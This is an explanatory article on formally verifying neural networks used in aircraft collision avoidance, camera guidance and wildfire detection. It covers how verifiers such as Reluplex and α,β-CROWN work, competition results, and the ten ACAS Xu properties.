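# Formal verification of neural networks in aircraft and wildfire detection systems

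## Neural networks in aircraft and fire detectors, and what a proof about them says

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a defined set. Engineers have used such proofs on conventional software and computer chips for decades. Neural networks came later and are harder to verify, because nobody writes their behaviour down. A training procedure adjusts thousands, sometimes millions, of numbers until the network reproduces a collection of examples, and reading those numbers tells an engineer almost nothing about how the network behaves between the examples. This difficulty matters in aviation because regulators want evidence before a system flies.

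Four learned functions come up again and again in this work:

- A collision adviser takes in the distance and direction of a nearby aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and puts out a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.
- A camera network for taxiing or landing takes in an image from the aircraft and puts out an estimate of where the aircraft is relative to the centreline or the runway.
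- A wear estimator takes in recent sensor readings from a piece of equipment and puts out an estimate of its remaining service life.
- An airborne wildfire detector takes in two successive infrared images of a suspicious patch of ground and puts out a confidence score, which triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

The collision adviser best known to verification researchers is part of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on an early prototype of its networks in *Reluplex*. The wildfire detector comes from the Israeli company Elbit Systems, and *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) is the latest description of it. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes two camera-guided systems, one for landing and one for automatic taxiing, among the use cases in its guidance on machine learning.

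### What the network computes

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers through which numbers travel in one direction, from input to output. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the results through a simple function, the activation. In symbols, layer i computes

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_{i−1} is the incoming list, W_i the table of weights, b_i the list of added constants (the biases) and σ the activation. Training fixes the weights and biases. For a static network, the kind that most certification work assumes, they never change again in service.

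The activation function that matters most for verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without some such function between them, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships. Each ReLU adds a possible bend, which makes the network more flexible, but these bends are also the main reason proofs about it take so much computing time.

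*veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the Elbit detector, includes a toy network small enough to follow by hand. For the inputs 1 and 3, the first weighted sums are 13 and −6. The ReLUs keep the 13 and replace the −6 with 0. A final weighted sum gives the output, 65. The networks in aircraft do the same kind of calculation with more steps.

### Properties, queries and their outcomes

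A property is a claim that every input meeting a condition P produces an output meeting a condition Q. For a collision adviser, P might describe an intruder close by and directly ahead, and Q might require that the advice is not "clear of conflict". A program can only work with these conditions once they are written as arithmetic. P becomes a range for each of the five inputs, and Q becomes a comparison between outputs. In the ACAS Xu networks, the lowest score marks the best action, so the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest.

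A verifier is a program that takes the network, P and Q, and searches for an input that meets P but violates Q. Each combination of a network, a P and a Q is one query. In their report on the annual contest between verifiers, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call a query an instance and give it a time limit.

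Suppose the claim is that the toy network always produces an output above 25. P then places no restriction on the input, and the verifier looks for an input whose output is 25 or less. The inputs 1 and 0 produce 20, so the claim is false. Katz and colleagues draw an even smaller network, with one input and two ReLUs, whose output always equals its input. Take P to be "the input lies between 1 and 2" and Q to be "the output is at least 1". No input can violate this claim because the output equals the input, and this one-line argument covers all the infinitely many numbers in the interval. For a real network, the argument runs to millions of steps and a machine has to find it, but it is just as conclusive.

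A query can end in three ways:

- Proved: no input that meets P breaks Q. Papers write UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable".
- Refuted: the verifier found a violation, and it hands over the offending input as a counterexample. Papers write SAT.
- Unresolved: time ran out, or the method could not reach a conclusion.

A SAT result means the network can violate the desired property, which confuses newcomers because the label sounds like good news. Researchers give the verifier the negation of the property they want, which describes a failure, and SAT means that some input produces that failure. An unresolved query is not evidence either way, however long the search ran.

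How far to trust a verifier's answer depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, decides every query of the kind it accepts; *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound (2024)* describes this as returning a proof or a counterexample in finite time. That time can be impractically long, so even complete verifiers leave some queries unresolved. Incomplete verifiers usually save time by computing a range of outputs somewhat wider than the true range. If the wider range satisfies Q, the property is proved. If it doesn't, the property may still hold, unless the verifier finds a concrete counterexample. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) warn in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that such a method can report a violation where the property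 actually holds.

Safety depends on a verifier's soundness rather than its completeness. An unsound verifier can lead to a false guarantee in a certification file, whereas an incomplete one wastes an engineer's time. The competition's scoring reflects this difference. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, and a proof is harder to check.

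### How much of the input space, and how much of the flight

Some properties concern the neighbourhood of a single recorded input. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate receives the same label as x. This is a local property. A global property covers all possible inputs. (There is plenty of room in between, and many collision-avoidance properties sit there: they cover a large region, such as every encounter with a distant and slow intruder.)

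Global robustness covers all inputs rather than a small region, but it is harder to define and verify than local robustness. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has borders between classes where a tiny change of input flips the label, so it cannot meet a requirement that small changes never alter the label. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence (2024)* therefore includes the network's confidence in the property. Katz and colleagues instead require that two nearby inputs never receive very different scores. Verification is harder because their encoding needs two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer confined to a small region.

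The other, more basic difficulty is defining the set of inputs that a proof should cover. This set can be written down when the inputs are five numbers with known physical limits, but not when it is "all infrared images that contain a wildfire". Amir and colleagues wanted to prove that their network recognises any possible wildfire in any possible image, but found this hard even to formulate rigorously. For cameras and infrared sensors, the usual practice is therefore to take recorded images one at a time and prove something about variations on each. A thousand such proofs are useful, but they cover only variations on a thousand images, and the next image the aircraft records will probably fall outside all of them.

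Open-loop verification checks single outputs of the network, such as the advice it gives for a particular encounter geometry. Closed-loop verification checks how the network and the aircraft behave together over time, as each output changes the next input. The distinction matters because an adviser could issue a defensible turn at every instant and still alternate between left and right until the two aircraft meet. Katz and colleagues checked the advice and left it to later work to show that following it avoids collisions. Closed-loop proofs also need a mathematical model of the aircraft's motion, and any error in that model carries over to the conclusion.

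### What a million passed tests establish

Developers of an ACAS X system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters as part of earlier certification work. If a million independent cases, drawn at random from real operating conditions, all pass, that gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three cases in a million fail. That would be enough for many purposes, but a function that runs once a second processes a million inputs in less than twelve days. The figure also doesn't show where the remaining failures lie or whether they cluster in the kind of encounter that kills people.

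The figure also assumes that the inputs are "drawn at random from the conditions of real operation". *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), points out that conditions in use rarely match those during development exactly, and performance typically drops when the inputs come from a different distribution.

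Could a network really behave well at a million points and badly between them? Three ReLUs are enough to build one that does. The expression

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − w) + ReLU(x − 2w)

equals zero everywhere except between 0 and 2w, where it rises to a spike. The width w can be as small as one likes, and a large enough weight on the result makes the spike as tall as one likes. Tests that happen to miss the interval will all pass. Nobody would build this on purpose, and training may seldom produce anything so extreme, but a finite sample cannot exclude it. A proof can. Amir and colleagues report a commercial version of the same concern: a client may want a guarantee that if the detector picks up a small fire in some scene, it will definitely pick up a stronger one there. No pass rate amounts to "definitely".

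### What a proof establishes

A proof covers the stated property, the stated input set and the model as encoded. Each of these can be narrower than it looks.

A fire detector can provably satisfy the property "a stronger fire never scores lower" and still be useless. A detector that gives every image the same low score satisfies it for all images, and a verifier would prove this quickly, but the detector would never raise an alarm. A developer who proves such properties therefore also needs evidence of ordinary accuracy, which comes from testing.

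An input set that lets every pixel of an image vary slightly contains many images that no camera will ever record, and it may leave out fog, glare or a dirty lens. A counterexample from such a set may expose a real weakness or may be an image that never occurs in flight, and someone who knows the sensor has to decide which. A single counterexample also does not show how common the failure is.

A proof applies to one particular set of weights, so retraining the network means running the queries again. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer on the aircraft rounds at every step. If a query includes a mathematical model of a lens or an airframe, the proof applies to that model rather than to the physical object.

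### Two terms from certification

An operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work, such as distances, light levels and weather. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system. According to Stefani (2026), EASA's guidelines require an applicant to show that verification has covered the entire design domain, but the domain is often only a list, which leaves a gap between defining it and demonstrating coverage. This gap directly affects formal verification, because a verification query needs numerical ranges and the list contains words like "haze".

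A design assurance level (DAL) is the degree of rigour required in developing an aircraft item. Levels are based on the severity of a failure and run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect. The US regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), also divides severity into five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. The level depends on what the item does in the aircraft, so the same network could need far stronger evidence as the sole source of landing guidance than as a cross-check on another instrument. For conventional software, part of that evidence is a trail from each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but a network trained on images has no comparable trail.

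## How a verifier proves or refutes a property

Verifiers for ReLU networks come in two broad families. One family turns the query into linear constraints with a choice to make at each ReLU, and searches through the choices. The other calculates a guaranteed range for the output and cuts the problem into smaller ones when that range is too wide. The best current tools borrow from both. A function with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how they work:

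g(s) = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1.5).

The input s runs from 1 to 2, and the property is g(s) ≥ 1.

### A first attempt with intervals

Interval arithmetic bounds the output with the least computation, by carrying a lowest and a highest value through each operation. For s between 1 and 2, ReLU(s) lies between 1 and 2, and ReLU(s − 1.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The output's lower bound is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and its upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. The range [0, 2] is sound, but it includes values below 1, so it doesn't prove the property.

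Interval arithmetic gets 0 by combining the lowest value of ReLU(s), which occurs at s = 1, with the highest value of ReLU(s − 1.5), which occurs at s = 2. These values cannot occur together because both terms depend on the same s, but interval arithmetic ignores that dependence.

The verifier can complete the proof by splitting the range at s = 1.5, where the second ReLU bends. Below 1.5, the second ReLU outputs zero, so g(s) = s, which is at least 1. Above 1.5, it passes its input through, so g(s) = s − 2(s − 1.5) = 3 − s, which is at least 1 as long as s does not exceed 2. These two cases cover the whole range, so the property holds.

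If s may go up to 2.2, the property fails. The formula 3 − s still applies there, and the input 2.2 is a counterexample because g(2.2) = 2.2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.8.

### Exact search: Reluplex and Marabou

Every ReLU has two linear cases, inactive when its input is negative and active when its input is positive. Once every ReLU is fixed to one case, the whole network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, can decide the query. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network.

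Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, puts off the choice for as long as possible. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and it lets the two disagree for a while. Take g with s between 1 and 2.2, and look for an output y of 0.8 or less. ReLU(s) needs no choice, because s is always positive. Call the input of the other ReLU b and its output f, so that b = s − 1.5 and y = s − 2f. One possible run goes like this:

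1. The search starts at s = 1, where b = −0.5, f = 0 and y = 1. The output is too high, so a simplex step raises f to 0.1, which brings y down to 0.8.
2. All the linear constraints now hold, but the ReLU is broken: an input of −0.5 should give 0 rather than 0.1. Reluplex repairs it by raising b to 0.1, which moves s to 1.6. To keep y at 0.8, f must now rise to 0.4, and the pair disagrees again.
3. Further repairs move s to 1.9, 2.05 and 2.125. Each one halves the remaining distance to 2.2, and none of them gets there.
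4. After a set number of repairs to the same ReLU (Katz and colleagues chose five), Reluplex splits it into its two cases. The inactive case gives y = s, which cannot be 0.8 because s is at least 1. The active case gives y = 3 − s, and simplex finds s = 2.2.

With the original range, which stops at 2, both cases fail. The inactive case would need s below 1 to push the output below 1, and the active case would need s above 2. Reluplex then reports UNSAT, which proves the property.

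Deriving bounds makes even this one split unnecessary. Rearranging the output equation gives f = (s − y)/2. Since s is at least 1 and y is at most 0.8, f is at least 0.1, and a ReLU with a positive output must be active. Reluplex derives such bounds throughout the search. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of all the others. Reluplex also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the conflict, Reluplex can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once rather than try their alternatives.

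To test how much delaying splits helps, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general-purpose logic solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Every query had a violation to find, and the time limit was four hours per query. Two of the logic solvers found no violations and the other two found two each. Gurobi solved three queries in about a second each and timed out on the five that needed splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

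Katz and a larger group released Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2019. It keeps the simplex search with delayed splitting but also accepts other functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several numbers. It can divide the input region among several processors. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer before it.

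### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Bound propagation tries to avoid the choice between cases by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line through the two end points of its graph never falls below it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the worked example, s − 1.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the formula gives ReLU(s − 1.5) ≤ 0.5s − 0.5. Putting this into g gives

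g(s) ≥ s − 2(0.5s − 0.5) = 1.

The verifier proves the property without a split. The line keeps the ReLU's output connected to s, so the s terms cancel. Interval arithmetic failed on the same query because it replaced that output with a lower and an upper bound, which don't depend on s.

For s up to 2.2, the line becomes steeper and the lower bound on g drops to 0.8, at s = 2.2. That bound neither proves nor refutes the property, but it makes s = 2.2 a good candidate to test, and running g on that input produces the counterexample.

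Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 bounds the ReLU from below. To compute a lower bound on the output, the verifier uses the lower line for each ReLU that enters the output with a positive weight and the upper line for each one that enters with a negative weight.

A harder query on the same function shows what happens when the lines are too loose. Let s run from −1 to 2, and let the property be g(s) ≥ 0, which is true. Both ReLUs can now be in either case. The upper line for the second ReLU is (s + 1)/6, so

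g(s) ≥ αs − (s + 1)/3.

With α at 0 or 1, the guaranteed minimum is −1. With α = 1/3, the s terms cancel and the minimum rises to −1/3, the highest these lines can give. This is still below zero, so the verifier has to split the range of s, for example at s = 0. For negative s, both ReLUs are inactive and g is exactly 0. For s between 0 and 2, the first ReLU is active and the second is still undecided, but the second's upper line tightens to s/4. Then g(s) ≥ s − s/2 = s/2, which is never negative on this range, so one split is enough.

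In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier calculates a bound for each piece, discards the pieces where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest. In the worst case, it splits every ReLU and reaches the same linear cases as exact search, so it can be complete for ReLU networks.

The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which won the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The α refers to the adjustable slopes, which the tool tunes together by gradient ascent, moving each slope in the direction that improves the bound. The β refers to the conditions that splits add. When a split falls on a ReLU deep inside the network, the condition "its input is negative" does not translate into a simple range for the network's inputs, so the tool has to include it in the bound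 another way.

In the left-hand half of the last example, suppose the verifier sets the first ReLU to zero but keeps the old line for the second ReLU and the old range for s, from −1 to 2. The bound is then −(s + 1)/3, with a minimum of −1. The split guarantees that s is not positive, so adding βs, with β zero or more, cannot raise the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound. Choosing β = 1/3 cancels the s terms and raises the minimum to −1/3. Recomputing the range of the second ReLU under the same condition then shows that it is inactive, and the bound becomes 0.

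These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast and for many pieces at once. The α,β-CROWN team also uses techniques such as extra linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations and, for smaller networks, a mixed integer solver that treats each undecided ReLU as a yes-or-no variable. Other entrants carry geometric shapes through the layers instead of pairs of lines. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on a graphics processor.

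### Why the problem is NP-complete, and how little that predicts

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding a query about a ReLU network is NP-complete. Membership in NP is the easy half: given a counterexample, one run of the network confirms it. The other half shows that a network can encode a hard logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" and looks for true and false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates this clause:

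1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

The result is 0 when x₃ is 1 and the other two are 0, which is the only way to break the clause, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can reach the number of clauses. The inputs also have to be 0 or 1 rather than something in between. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) gives the distance from x to the nearer of the two, so requiring it to be zero does the job. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this step also lets x = 0.5 through, but the substitution repairs the argument.)

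A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But this applies to the hardest queries as networks grow, and doesn't determine how long any particular query takes. On one ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, Katz and colleagues proved robustness around a single input in 6 seconds when each coordinate could vary by 0.01. At 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. Around another input to the same network, the proof at 0.1 took 863 seconds.

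The 2025 competition included a benchmark of 100 networks that encode logic puzzles in this way, with up to 100 variables each. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, decided all 100, while nnenum decided 44. Random puzzles of this size are far from the hardest that exist, but the results show that tools can still decide some queries that use the encoding behind the NP-completeness proof.

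### What drives the cost

Only undecided ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative over the input set, make verification harder. A ReLU whose input stays positive, or stays negative, over the whole set is a linear operation. In the worked example, one ReLU was undecided for s between 1 and 2, and both were undecided for s between −1 and 2, which made a split necessary. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark tests the effect of undecided ReLUs by rewriting networks to compute the same function with more of them. On the resulting collection, which also keeps some original networks, α,β-CROWN decided 78 percent of the queries and the French tool PyRAT decided 35 percent.

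The number of inputs determines whether splitting the input range is practical. Halving the range of every input produces 32 pieces for a collision adviser with five inputs, but would produce 2^3072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. PyRAT therefore splits input ranges on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. With very few inputs, network size hardly matters. In one benchmark with two inputs and networks of up to 67 million parameters (weights and biases), five tools decided all 32 queries.

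When a ReLU is undecided, meaning its input could be negative or positive, its linear bounds loosen as the input range widens. For an input between −0.5 and 0.5, the upper line lies 0.25 above the true value at the bend. With a range a tenth as wide, the gap shrinks to 0.025. In a deep network, the gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so more ReLUs become undecided there and loosen the bounds further. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) addresses this looseness in a related family of methods that encloses activations with quadratic rather than linear inequalities. For ReLU networks, it uses tighter ranges for individual neurons and accounts for dependencies between neurons.

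Proving a property with loose bounds also takes more computation when the network only barely satisfies it. In the first example, for s from 1.5 to 2, interval arithmetic can prove g(s) ≥ 0.9 after two cuts, at 1.7 and 1.9. But it can't prove g(s) ≥ 1 with any number of cuts, because g(2) is exactly 1 and any piece that ends at 2 gets a lower bound slightly below 1. Developers can partly control how hard a network is to verify by using training methods designed to make verification easier.

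### What the tools handled in 2025

The 2025 competition ran seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Each tool ran on one rented cloud machine, for instance one with 32 virtual processors and a single graphics card. Whoever proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each query, and the limits for a benchmark could total at most six hours. The limit was 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query, 100 seconds for most image classifiers, and 20 seconds for a sentence classifier. These limits suit a contest, but a developer preparing a certification file could let a query run for a week.

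Five of the benchmarks come from aerospace or close to it:

- the ACAS Xu collision adviser;
- three networks from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component;
- a taxiing controller, joined to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading;
- a stability check for the controller of a simulated quadrotor;
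- another Collins Aerospace network, with 1.2 million inputs, for which the organisers had not yet received a description.

The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on these five and, for comparison, on four benchmarks from general image recognition.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of equipment | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
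| Taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Quadrotor stability | 6 | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace, large input | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

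The number of unresolved queries does not rise with the number of parameters. VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, left none open, while the transformers, which are among the smallest but use more complicated operations than ReLU, left 75. The choice of queries partly explains this. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the proposers removed queries that a simple bound calculation could already prove, so the tool's success rates are lower than they would be on an ordinary selection. The VGG-16 queries change anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and changing one pixel leaves most ReLUs decided.

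The Collins network with 1.2 million inputs is the closest in size to a real camera image. Only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT returned results on it, and each found counterexamples for all six queries. These refutations are useful, but they don't show whether either tool could prove a true property of a network like this.

One entrant, SobolBox, shows what happens when sampling stands in for proof. It evaluates the network at well-spread points, refines the extremes it finds, and reports a property as holding when nothing turns up. On the sentence classifiers, 382 of the queries that it had reported as safe counted as wrong once the organisers accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth. (Why a counterexample should need a tolerance at all is a question of rounding.)

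### Do exact methods stop at a few thousand neurons?

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that formal verification is "computationally intractable for networks exceeding a few thousand neurons". They attribute this to NP-completeness, citing the 2017 Reluplex paper. This common claim is their argument for certifying networks by statistical sampling instead.

NP-completeness doesn't set a number of neurons beyond which queries become infeasible, and verifiers can decide some queries about very large networks. VGG-16 in its standard layout has about 13.5 million ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 queries about it and refuted the other. nnenum, which relies on linear programming and geometric sets, proved 14.

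Levy and Perl would have a stronger case if their claim were about the size of the input set. The proofs for large image networks cover small variations on individual images, and none of these benchmarks covers anything like "every image of a runway". For a large network over a large region, most ReLUs are undecided and the bounds are loose, and nothing in the 2025 results suggests that the tools can handle this. The original claim may also be accurate for Reluplex itself, since the tools that handle large networks no longer rely mainly on simplex.

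They also report that an exact algorithm timed out after 24 hours on benchmarks slightly larger than the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. That algorithm calculates what fraction of the input region violates the property, so it has to account for the whole region. A verifier only has to decide whether a violation exists, so it can stop at the first one it finds, and it can discard a piece of the region as soon as a rough bound proves it safe. The timeout is therefore weak evidence about how large a network a verifier can handle.

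Another objection is that a verifier needs the network's weights, which vendors of commercial models keep secret. This objection is decisive for a model behind a web service. It matters much less for an aircraft, because the company that trained the network has the weights and needs to get the network approved.

### File formats, and operations that verifiers do not accept

A query usually consists of two files. The network comes in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a general format that stores the operations of a network and its weights as a graph. The property comes in VNNLIB, a text format that names the inputs and outputs and lists conditions on them. Ladner and colleagues kept both formats for the 2026 competition. For g with the wider range, the property file could look like this:

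```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 1))
(assert (<= X_0 2.2))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.8))
```

X_0 is the input s and Y_0 is the output. The conditions describe a violation of the property, and a small mistake in writing them can reverse the verdict. For the original range and the property g(s) ≥ 1, a violation is an output less than 1. If an engineer writes "at most 1" instead, the verifier will correctly return SAT because g(1) = 1, even though the property holds.

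VNNLIB allows "or" as well as "and", which classifiers need: the failure of a robustness property is that some other class, any of them, gets the best score. Several benchmark proposers still had to work around the formats or the tools:

- The taxiing property compares the controller's output with a formula that contains its input. VNNLIB could not express this, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs into the output layer.
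- A benchmark on power grids needs sines and cosines, which VNNLIB does not support. The proposers built them into the network, and four of the seven tools returned results.
- A database application chooses its second network according to the output of its first. Verifiers could not readily handle this switch, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the whole arrangement.
- The vision transformers use batch normalisation, a fixed linear rescaling once training is over, in place of the usual layer normalisation, which recalculates its scale for every input.

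Verifiers differ in which operations they accept, though weighted sums, convolutions and ReLUs are safe choices. α,β-CROWN also accepts sigmoids, trigonometric functions and several kinds of pooling, while nnenum is built for ReLU networks and entered 11 of the 16 main benchmarks. Only α,β-CROWN returned results for traffic sign networks that reduce numbers to plus or minus one. Two tools returned results for the large-input Collins network, which contains a squaring operation and a variant of ReLU that outputs a fraction of each negative value instead of zero. Exact search in the style of Reluplex cannot handle smooth curves, because it relies on simplex, which only works with functions made of straight pieces.

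A developer who chooses an architecture before choosing a verifier may have to replace an operation or train a simpler network. The proof then covers only the new network, so the developer must either install that network in the aircraft or show separately that the original behaves the same way.

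## Collision avoidance: checking the network's advice

ACAS Xu steers an unmanned aircraft away from other traffic by advising it to turn, climb or descend. The networks in the verification literature cover only the turns. They are based on a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an encounter in which each manoeuvre has a certain probability of leading to each possible next situation, and bad outcomes are penalised. Working backwards through this model gives every advisory a score in every situation, and the system picks the advisory with the best score.

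The networks' five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction θ and heading ψ, both relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a score table that also uses the time τ until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advisory, which helps keep the advice from switching back and forth. Among the five advisories, a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3, enough to complete a full circle in two minutes.

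The table stores five scores for each of 120 million situations. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the table was thinned out to about 1/180 of its original size. Modern computers easily hold 2 gigabytes, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore wanted a version that could run on existing equipment, and they considered anything under 120 megabytes small enough.

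### From one table to 45 networks

They solved this by training a neural network to reproduce the scores. The best two scores in a situation are often close, so a small error can swap them and change the advice. With ordinary squared-error training, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating one of the others, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94 percent.

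The resulting network had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 megabytes. It disagreed with the table about the best advisory at 2.02 percent of the grid points (roughly 2.4 million), and running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. To reduce the running time, the developers divided the table by previous advisory (five values) and by τ (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds) and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one small network has to run in any given situation. The split also makes verification easier, because each small network has five inputs instead of seven.

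In 10 million simulated encounters, the table had 1.472 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. The first set of 45 networks had a rate a quarter higher, at 1.846. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.451. If every encounter counts equally, the final networks had 21 fewer near collisions than the table over the whole simulation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

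All of these networks are research prototypes. Katz and colleagues verified an early set with 300 ReLUs per network, while those Julian and colleagues describe have 270, so the proofs and the simulation results do not cover exactly the same networks. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) still treat neural compression as research into fitting the system onto current avionics, where a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. ACAS Xu has published standards, ED-275 and DO-386, but how manufacturers implement them in the units they sell is a separate matter. The verification results are not evidence that any fielded ACAS Xu contains a neural network.

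### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the prototypes. Two of the team, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the networks. They had plots of the advice around the aircraft that showed large areas with the same advice, but the plots came from a finite set of samples and could have missed exceptions between them. The properties fall into three groups, which rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advice within an alerting region, and strong turns while τ is high. The paper cites no regulation or safety requirement as their source.

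Three of them look like this in numbers:

- **Property 1** concerns a distant and much slower intruder. The distance is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres), the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's is at most 60. The score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.
- **Property 3** concerns an intruder directly ahead and approaching. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, θ is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, ψ is at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite), and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, which in these networks marks the best advisory.
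- **Property 7** concerns aircraft with 100 seconds left before they lose vertical separation, when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". It covers every angle, every distance up to 60,760 feet, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Neither strong turn may have the lowest score.

Property 1 limits only one of the five scores, so a network could satisfy it and still advise a strong turn to avoid a slow intruder 17 kilometres away.

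The table shows what Reluplex, the simplex-based exact verifier, made of all ten. The hours are totals over the networks it decided.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: limit on the "clear of conflict" score | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
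| 3. Intruder close ahead, approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
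| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 queries, refuted 36 and left 5 open. The decided ones took about ten days of computing.

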